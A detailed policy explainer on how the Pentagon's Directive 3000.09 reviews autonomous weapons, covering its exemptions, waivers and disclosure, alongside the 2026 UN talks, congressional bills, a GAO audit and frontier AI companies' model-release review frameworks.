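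The group's best objection to legal review is that international law has no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs. Competent reviewers in two countries could therefore disagree about the same drone, with no agreed standard to show which of them is wrong. Reviewers also consider one weapon at a time, and the group feared that each approval would make the next one easier. The existing rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants do imply some human control, as supporters of review could point out, but they let the state that wants the weapon decide how much.

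National reviewers would still have to apply a treaty, and the campaign group says that agreed rules would make their work more consistent. But a treaty would do little about untested models or late referrals unless it also covered them.

### The UN talks in late 2026

The December 2025 rolling text said that states "should" conduct legal reviews, in addition to their legal obligations. In *Box IV* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the expert group to delete the reference to existing obligations and negotiate the text into a binding instrument. By September the paragraph on reviews also included "as appropriate", which Peru wanted to remove in case anyone read it as weakening the existing duty.

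On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its final report by consensus, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used the word "must" and said the word reflected only the obligations each state already had. Turkey is not a party to the Protocol, so by its reading the paragraph gives it no new duty to conduct legal reviews.

Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

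The CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide on negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once so that people keep meaningful control when weapons use force. A decade earlier, the ICRC had said that states could not leave the fundamental questions about these weapons solely to national reviews.

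The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Both had disappeared from the text by 3:30 a.m. The CCW decides by consensus, so any party can also block whatever the next two years of talks produce.

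## Which autonomous weapons need senior approval at the Pentagon?

The United States has had a national rule on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09. Broadly, a weapon needs senior approval if it can choose its own targets, unless it only defends against attacking equipment or only uses non-lethal means such as jamming. Whether a weapon needs approval can depend on small details of its design or of how its sponsor describes it.

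The January 2023 version still appears to be in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for an update by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published one by early December. On 23 September, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage review as current. The memorandum does not specify any change to the approvals or exemptions. It requires the update to fit a wider policy that includes both "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and rigorous testing, which leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion over what to change.

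### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Selecting means identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, to attack. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), referred to "a human operator", while the 2023 definition refers only to "an operator". Dropping the word "human" probably changes nothing, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

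Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. They still count as autonomous because they will fire if that person does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Even a missile that locks on after launch, when nobody can check what it has found, can be semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets.

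The operator may also select a particular group of targets, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks. If the operator instead orders the weapon to destroy any tank of a given model, the weapon selects the targets.

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its sponsor intends it to do. A weapon that can choose targets itself, but is intended only for targets chosen by an operator, seems to meet both definitions. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons resolves this conflict in the sponsor's favour, because the only weapons it leaves out are those with a mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them, and this mismatch would be a good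 one to fix first.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", usually understood as a person who approves each attack, although many people believe it does one or the other. Horowitz, who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the text.

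The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary doesn't define "appropriate". The use of force covers more than the choice of each target. A commander who decides to launch a weapon, and sets where it may search, for how long and for what kinds of target, has exercised some judgement even if the weapon selects the individual targets. The reviewers decide whether that is enough for a given weapon.

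The standard requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon that nobody could confine to an area would presumably fail this standard. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons and to weapons that need no senior review.

The belief that the Pentagon requires a human in the loop probably comes from the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A service can avoid the need for senior approval by leaving target selection to an operator, but it is not required to do so.

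The senior review depends on autonomy, so a simple autonomous weapon with no machine learning can need approval while a sophisticated AI targeting aid does not. As NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. It leaves guidance on AI testing to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. But it does require the services to test whether weapons with AI are robust, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram their algorithms on new data.

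### Approval before development and again before fielding

The service that wants the weapon must send its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the emerging capabilities office, before formal development begins. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, a set decision point in the Pentagon's buying process. For a smaller one, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the early technology maturation phase.

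Three officials must approve the weapon at this stage. Two of them and one other official must also approve it before it is fielded.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
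| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | The service has demonstrated it, including through training and doctrine |
| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon, and shown that engineers can correct it fast enough |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to comply | Use will comply |
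| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

The directive requires approval from all three, so any one of them can stop the weapon. They judge the design and plans before development, and evidence about the finished weapon before fielding.

Before development, the officials must also verify that the weapon's targeting logic and intended use account for risks to "non-targets", the people and things the commander doesn't want to hit. The fielding list has no matching item. If a weapon's recognition software turned out worse at sparing civilians than its designers had promised, the officials would have to catch this through the test results or the legal review, and they probably would if the tests were good.

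Neither list contains a number. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not removing all risk by never firing. The research under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself contains none. Two sets of officials could therefore reach different decisions from the same error rate.

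An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group does the preparatory work for both approvals. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes contractors. The military services have no seats of their own, but when they ask for advice, the group can warn them of problems that reviewers are likely to raise. It makes no decisions itself, and the directive gives it no power to require a review of a weapon that nobody has submitted.

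Wood and Hamilton object to reviews that begin only when a weapon is ready to deploy, because by then the technology has moved on and engineers must fix any defect in every version built on top of it. The approval before development partly addresses this objection, although a weapon that relies on machine learning may not have a finished model to test at that point. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, whom the firms could consult when they wish, so that evidence builds up during development. This would probably speed up the reviews that take place, but it would do less to prevent reviews from being missed, because firms would decide whether to consult the advisers.

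### Experiments and prototypes

Like the first approval, the second doesn't cover laboratory work or field experiments, because the Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". The directive's general scope includes testing, so its rules on safe design may still apply to a prototype that the senior officials don't have to review.

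A prototype loses this freedom once a unit may use it in operations. The definition of fielding covers prototyping efforts and every route by which the Pentagon buys weapons, so a drone labeled a demonstration model still counts as fielded once it is available for combat. The case is harder to judge when a unit takes an experimental drone on deployment "to learn from", because it depends on whether the unit has permission to use the drone against a real enemy, and an outsider is unlikely to know that.

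### The exemptions

Four classes of weapon need no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode that is meant to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard, by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks". These are attacks that come too fast, or in too great numbers, for people to handle one by one.
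- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

The last three may engage only materiel (roughly, equipment rather than people). A weapon also needs no new review if an earlier approval covers it.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand or by laser, mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that is not a weapon system. An exempt weapon does not need the senior review, but the directive's rules on design, testing and training still apply to it, as does the ordinary legal review.

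The Pentagon added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending". A drone over enemy territory is always at risk, so almost any weapon on it could count as defensive. Kallenborn gave the example of a robotic dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them without senior approval as long as it did not target people.

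The directive's wording supports Kallenborn. The exemption for crewed ships and bases covers only "local defense" to intercept an attack that is fast or massive. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles has neither limit and requires only that the weapon be defending the vehicle. The directive therefore restricts weapons that protect crews more than weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. This is odd, because the usual argument for letting a machine fire on its own is that people will die if it waits.

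The 2023 version also extended the older exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base or ship it protects. The exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, whose design must let a person stop an attack even when the weapon system malfunctions. A weapon that nobody could stop if its link were jammed therefore arguably needs senior review. Breaking Defense concluded that a weapon used in networked defence may fire even if the network fails and no supervisor can see what it is doing, but that permission is not in the text.

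Most of the other changes from 2012 were procedural. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained the working group, a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review, and the AI ethics principles the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. It also reassigned duties because the Pentagon had split its acquisition office in two in 2018. Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, and attributed its timing to a rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. His description fits the basic structure, since both versions require two approvals and ban nothing, but it understates the importance of the exemptions, which took a whole class of weapons out of senior review.

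### The waiver

Only the three under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, who would otherwise conduct the review, may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for an urgent-need waiver. A service that wants one must therefore persuade one of these officials first, which at least prevents it from bypassing them unnoticed.

A waiver can lift both approvals and everything the officials would have had to verify. Other parts of the directive still require the service to test the weapon and have lawyers review it, but senior officials no longer have to check that it has done so properly.

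The directive does not define "urgent military need", limit how long a waiver lasts, or require a review once the emergency is over. The Pentagon must now tell Congress how long it expects a waiver to last, but a weapon that reached troops under a waiver could lawfully stay with them for years.

### Four invented weapons

The table shows how the 2023 text applies to four imaginary weapons, and then to each weapon with one feature changed. The loitering munition is a small drone that circles an area until it dives onto a target and explodes.

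| Weapon | Senior review? | Change | Senior review after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence on a crewed ship, which a sailor can stop | No | The sailor can no longer stop it | Yes |
| Loitering munition whose operator picks each target | No | The operator picks a model of tank instead | Yes |
| The same munition, choosing its own targets | Yes | An uncrewed truck carries it for self-defence, under supervision | Arguably not |
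| The self-targeting munition, approved against tanks and now also meant for rocket launchers | Yes | The original approval was for "armoured and artillery vehicles" | Probably not |

The ship's system is exempt because it meets every condition: it has a supervisor, shoots only at missiles, and protects a crewed vessel against an attack that leaves no time to think. If the navy also wanted it to fire at the launcher on the shore, the weapon would probably need approval, because it would no longer just be intercepting an attack. If the navy took the crew off the ship, however, the weapon would only have to be "defending" the vessel, rather than intercepting an attack. The navy could argue that destroying the launcher does that, so the weapon might not need a review.

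For the loitering munition, the distinction depends on the options in the operator's on-screen menu. An operator who marks a specific vehicle or column of vehicles on the video has selected the target, but one who ticks a box for a type of vehicle and draws a circle on the map has not. The aircraft, the warhead and most of the software could be identical in both cases, and the operator might feel equally in control.

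The manufacturer might sell a single version with both functions and let each customer switch one off. If the US Army intends any use of the autonomous mode, the whole weapon needs approval. If it records that it intends to use only the other mode, the exemption seems to apply, even though the weapon still contains the code for choosing targets. Commanders would need specific approval to later use or modify the weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. This safeguard depends on a commander knowing, during a war, how the weapon was classified years earlier.

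If the munition chooses its own targets, letting a supervisor abort its attacks does not exempt it, because it is attacking rather than defending. Mounting it on an uncrewed supply truck might exempt it. The sponsor would argue that it protects the truck by destroying enemy vehicles that come near. The directive sets no distance, so how near is a matter of judgement, and a munition that can circle for an hour could "defend" a truck from something many kilometres away. A strict reviewer would reject this reading, but a reviewer sees the case only if the sponsor has doubts about it or asks the working group.

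A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or likely countermeasures differ so substantially from those of the approved weapon that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Rocket launchers would clearly be a new target for a munition approved for tanks, but an approval for "armoured and artillery vehicles" would already cover them, even if nobody had tested the software on one. A service that expects its list of targets to grow therefore has good reason to ask for broad wording the first time.

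Retraining is harder to classify than a new target. Suppose the engineers keep the munition's target list but retrain its recognition model on pictures from the current war. Whether they have changed its "system algorithms" depends on whether that term, which the directive doesn't define, includes what the model has learned or only the program that runs it. The directive does require the service to test any changes made after the weapon's initial operational testing, so somebody should notice if the munition gets worse. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing an update can take longer than building the next one. The senior officials would hear of the retraining only if the service decided that it made a substantial difference.

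## Has the Pentagon's senior review ever been used?

The review has probably been used, but the Pentagon has never publicly named a weapon that passed, failed or skipped it. It last gave a clear answer in March 2019, when a spokesperson said no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Officials have declined to answer since 2023, although one said that year that the process had started.

### What officials have disclosed

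On 30 January 2023, days after the revised directive came out, campaigners at a briefing asked the Pentagon about its past use of the review. The Pentagon replied that it couldn't comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* contrasted this reply with the clearer 2019 statement.

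Michael Horowitz gave a similar answer that summer. He called the new working group "essentially a clearing house" for people unsure whether their systems needed review, and said there were always "lots of conversations" about different systems. These conversations come before a referral, so the group could be busy even if no weapon had reached the senior officials.

The best evidence that the Pentagon has used the review comes from August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop "We have started that [3000.09] process", but said little more "because it's not unclassified". The expert more likely meant that at least one weapon had entered the review than that the working group had begun its work. The published directive had already announced the group, which left little about it to classify, and the expert added that officials were putting the new version's rigour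 into practice. The expert did not indicate the result.

In September 2023, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed any autonomous weapon and whether it had a policy of never confirming such assessments. A spokesperson had nothing to add. Almost three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* called the department "largely unforthcoming" about the review.

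A refusal to comment is weak evidence on its own that a review has taken place. Officials might refuse even when the number is zero, because if they said "none" whenever that was true, every "no comment" would reveal a review. But the Pentagon did say "none" in 2019. Either it adopted a stricter secrecy rule afterwards, or it had something to keep secret by 2023. The August remark makes the second explanation more likely.

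### Which explanation fits?

The exemptions best explain how the Pentagon could have autonomous weapons in service in 2019 and still report no reviews. Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary during the 2023 revision, said the department had used autonomous weapons for decades, and cited destroyers with the Aegis air defence system and Phalanx guns on ships and on land. The Army's Patriot missile batteries also have an automatic mode. When an operator supervises them, such weapons usually fall within the exemption for defending crewed ships and bases. The exemption does not guarantee that they are safe. Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003, according to Breaking Defense.

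The exemptions for defensive weapons don't cover autonomous weapons built for attack, yet none of these had needed a senior review. For the period up to early 2023, Horowitz gives the most plausible explanation, which is that the leading programmes were still experiments and so didn't need one. These programmes included the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

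This account has since become less convincing. At the end of September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it. The Pentagon would be unlikely to create a command for weapons it expected to stay in the laboratory, although operators might choose the targets for all of the command's drones.

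Some evidence suggests that designers have kept weapons semi-autonomous. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. That can't be literally true of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, but it may well describe most of the department's newer drones. If it does, those drones are semi-autonomous and don't need senior review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

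Evidence for waivers is weaker. The 2019 statement doesn't rule them out, and the 2026 war with Iran could have created an urgent military need, but no waiver appears to have become public. Secrecy can explain the lack of public information since 2023, but not the spokesperson's 2019 statement that no review had been required, unless the spokesperson was wrong or used "required" in a very narrow sense.

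Human Rights Watch and Horowitz describe the directive in similar terms. Horowitz said it prohibits no particular weapon. Wareham said much the same as a criticism, calling it "not a policy of self-restraint" and arguing that it helps the United States develop autonomous weapons as long as they meet existing legal and ethical rules. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms limits, told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version would encourage programme managers to go ahead because they now know which criteria they must meet. If Klare is right, a rise in senior reviews would be a sign that the Pentagon is building more autonomous weapons, not necessarily that it is controlling them more strictly.

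### Replicator as a test case

In August 2023 Hicks launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of "attritable" drones (cheap enough to lose) within two years. It is a good test of the explanations because it was meant to get drones into service quickly, so they could not remain experiments for long. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected it to face immense technological and personnel challenges.

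Any armed Replicator drone fielded by August 2025 that chose its own targets should have had senior approval, an exemption or a waiver. Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which suggests that many of the drones needed none of these. Some may have been unarmed scouts, which the directive doesn't cover, and others may have been armed but able to attack only targets an operator had selected.

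A few might have qualified as autonomous and still been exempt, such as a drone boat with a supervised gun that fires at equipment threatening the boat. An attack drone that searches for tanks by itself would have a much weaker case for exemption, and a two-year schedule would give its sponsor a strong reason to leave target selection to the operator or ask for a waiver. Hicks, who had signed the 2023 directive and launched Replicator, could grant that waiver as deputy secretary. She also had the most to lose from a delay, but there is no evidence that she used this power.

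The most likely explanation is that most Replicator drones lawfully avoided the review because they were unarmed or semi-autonomous. This rests mainly on Hicks's remark and the incentives, so it could easily be wrong for particular drones. Checking it would take more than a list of approvals. An outsider would need to know which drones are in service, what each one's software can do, and which modes the military services intended to use.

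### What Congress now requires the Pentagon to report

Congress has added a reporting duty in each of three successive defence acts. All the reports go to the defence committees.

| Defence act | What the Pentagon must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| 2025, section 1066 | Lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review or not approved | Each year from 31 December 2025 to 2029 |
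| 2026, section 1061 | Each waiver, with its rationale and expected duration | Within 30 days |

The yearly lists show Congress how often the review is used. Section 251 does not, though it makes it hard for the Pentagon to widen an exemption without Congress noticing. The U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems* required the first list to cover "all relevant time periods", so that list should have shown how often the review had been used since 2012, although the Secretary of Defense decides which periods are relevant. Each list must date its approvals and waivers. The committees could conclude from four empty lists that no weapon had entered the review or received a waiver in that time.

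Nothing public indicates whether the Pentagon met the first deadline, and the second falls at the end of December 2026. The law requires an unclassified report and allows a classified annex, but it doesn't require anyone to publish either, so the committees may already know whether the review has been used.

Even a complete report would leave out exempt weapons and those that nobody referred for review. In the worked example of 40 systems that an outsider would put in scope, the report would list one review and two waivers. It would omit the nine exemptions and the 28 systems whose sponsors thought the rule didn't apply. Section 1066 also doesn't define "lethal autonomous weapon system". Tan complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Pentagon will presumably apply its own definition when it compiles the lists.

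The 2026 act made the lists more useful. U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added legal reviews to the lists of waivers, pending cases and refusals. If lawyers reject a lethal autonomous weapon, the committees should now hear of it, which is unusual because governments rarely disclose the results of weapon reviews. Both acts also apply to any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid them by renaming or renumbering the policy.

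Waiver notices cover only waivers issued since the 2026 act took effect. An older waiver should appear in the first yearly list, but without the reasons a notice would include.

### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June, required the update by 3 September, but there was no public sign of it by early December. Section 251 would have required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees by the end of October if it had issued a new version in September without publishing it.

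The order gives few clues to what the new version will contain. The White House asked for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", without mentioning human judgment over the use of force, the central requirement of the current directive. Elsewhere the memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon that chooses its own targets could meet that definition if someone can monitor and correct it. The memorandum is therefore compatible with a stricter senior review, a looser one or none. It also creates no enforceable rights, so an outsider can't sue over the missed deadline.

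A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries (Gallego 2026). He also asked whether adversaries might provoke accidents to turn allies against US bases, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm issues. He requested answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the following week, and no reply seems to have become public since.

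None of the letter's questions is about whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. The closest is about whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, which seems to presuppose that such weapons are deployed.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. That priority would probably lead the services to reject weapons that often fail, but a commander in a war might still accept a weapon that usually destroys its target and sometimes mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. Horowitz also saw an opportunity for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

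### The Senate's attempt to put the review into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

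The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026). The bill would change the review in several ways, not all of which would make it stricter.

| | Current directive | Coons and Reed's bill |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who gives it | Three officials | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
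| Who approves fielding | Three officials | The same under secretary, in consultation with the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long it lasts | No fixed term | Three years |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt | Not among the listed exceptions |
| What officials may waive | The senior review | An updated legal review |

The bill would close several ways of avoiding review that could explain a low count. Prototypes would need review, so a programme could no longer avoid it by remaining experimental. The bill also covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" alongside weapons, which could bring in targeting software that leaves the final decision to a person. Weapons exempted under the old directive would need review unless a new exception applied. Because approvals would expire after three years, the count would be unlikely to stay at zero for long.

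However, the bill would reduce the number of officials who can block a weapon. Any of three officials can now do so at either stage. Under the bill, one under secretary would decide alone before development and would only have to consult the Vice Chairman before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to veto.

The bill also keeps generous exceptions. The one for supervised defences against fast or massive attacks would no longer require that the weapon protect a crewed ship or base, so Aegis and Phalanx would stay exempt and some other weapons would become exempt. The under secretary could also "temporarily" waive the updated legal review "for longer than one year", with no maximum, during a real conflict or for a compelling national interest.

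A statute would still be harder to change than a directive, which the president could order the Pentagon to rewrite in 90 days. But the quality of the review would depend on the testers. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft gives a large role to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose funding the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds.

The bill's future is uncertain. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence act on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the full House was expected to take it up by July. The Senate's version had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Around October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add robust safeguards.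 Neither chamber's text appears to have become law by early December. The delay means little, because Congress has often finished these acts late in December.

### Ten AI projects and the Pentagon's own guidelines

*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a rare view of individual military AI projects. It examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The study isn't about the senior review, but the directive requires autonomous weapons to follow the same ethical principles.

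GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different project, including automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, so the sample covers under 3% of the total. GAO also drew it from only selected parts of the department. The answers provide good examples but can't establish a rate for the whole Pentagon.

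Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Responsible AI tenets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be to their credit, since finding risks requires looking for them. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

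These teams were not necessarily breaking a rule. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that this was "not a department instruction". The directive is stricter. It requires senior officials to verify that monitoring is in place before they approve an autonomous weapon for fielding, so "don't know" would not be an acceptable answer. No senior official has to verify this if the same target-recognition software goes into a semi-autonomous weapon.

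The office that is supposed to help such teams had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO expected the Pentagon to leave the rest vacant. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports from the study that the council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work during the gap, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing.

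GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's roles and meeting schedule and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, but it had done neither by 22 October. As the council's case shows, a Pentagon oversight body can stop meeting for most of a year before the public hears of it. The council is separate from the working group that prepares senior reviews, though, so its lapse doesn't mean that senior reviews also stopped.

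GAO also reports that in August 2025 the Pentagon placed its chief digital and AI officer under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Coons and Reed's bill would make that under secretary the main reviewer, so one office would oversee the adoption of AI, the guidance on testing it and the approval of weapons that use it.

The other change came in January 2026, when a strategy memo said that Responsible AI means using models without usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons because it judged current models too unreliable. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service. A supplier's refusal could have served as an outside check on such weapons, so more depends on the senior review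 if suppliers can no longer set such limits.

### The counter-drone memos

In the autumn of 2026, Hegseth also tried to speed up the purchase and use of weapons that bring down drones. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) reported on a first memo from late September. A corrected version was dated 5 November.

The corrected memo sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, instead of through a deputy general counsel (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). It also drops a sentence about coordinating "a fielding review" with that deputy. The memo's footnote describes the edits as removing references to the deputy's post, so the deletion may be only an editorial cleanup. Nothing in Vincent's account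 suggests that either memo changes the approvals under Directive 3000.09.

Most counter-drone weapons probably don't need those approvals, because the exemptions cover jammers and most supervised base defences. But some of the drones over US bases may have been there for surveillance. Shooting down a single slow drone that was taking photographs might not count as intercepting a "time-critical or saturation" attack, so an autonomous gun that did this might need senior approval.

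The memo gives officials a reason not to raise that question, because they must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent does not mention a requirement to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon.

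## Who reviews a frontier AI model before release, and who can overrule them?

At the Pentagon, any one of three officials can block an autonomous weapon. At the leading AI companies, reviewers of frontier models mostly advise, and the company's senior executives decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a staff committee makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. No outside body appears to have a veto under any of the companies' frameworks.

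### Four companies compared

These frameworks change often. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, still appears to be the newest version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. The entries for Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe their frameworks from September 2025 and February 2025, respectively, which the companies may have revised since.

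| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | The policy's rules on the timing of risk reports | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Early tests suggest a dangerous capability |
| Who assesses the model | Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Staff, with outside review of some risk reports | Staff, who write a safety case | Staff, who write a recommendation |
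| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | An internal governance body | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Role of the board | Can reverse the decision | Hears of the decision before it takes effect (2025 version) | None specified | General oversight |
| What the company publishes | System cards | System cards and redacted risk reports | Model cards | Information on capabilities and limits |

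A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out its policy.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to release a model, but the model goes out if the board does nothing. That makes the board a weaker check than a Pentagon under secretary, who has to sign before a weapon can go ahead.

### Who advises and who decides at OpenAI

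OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

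Staff first run automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk.

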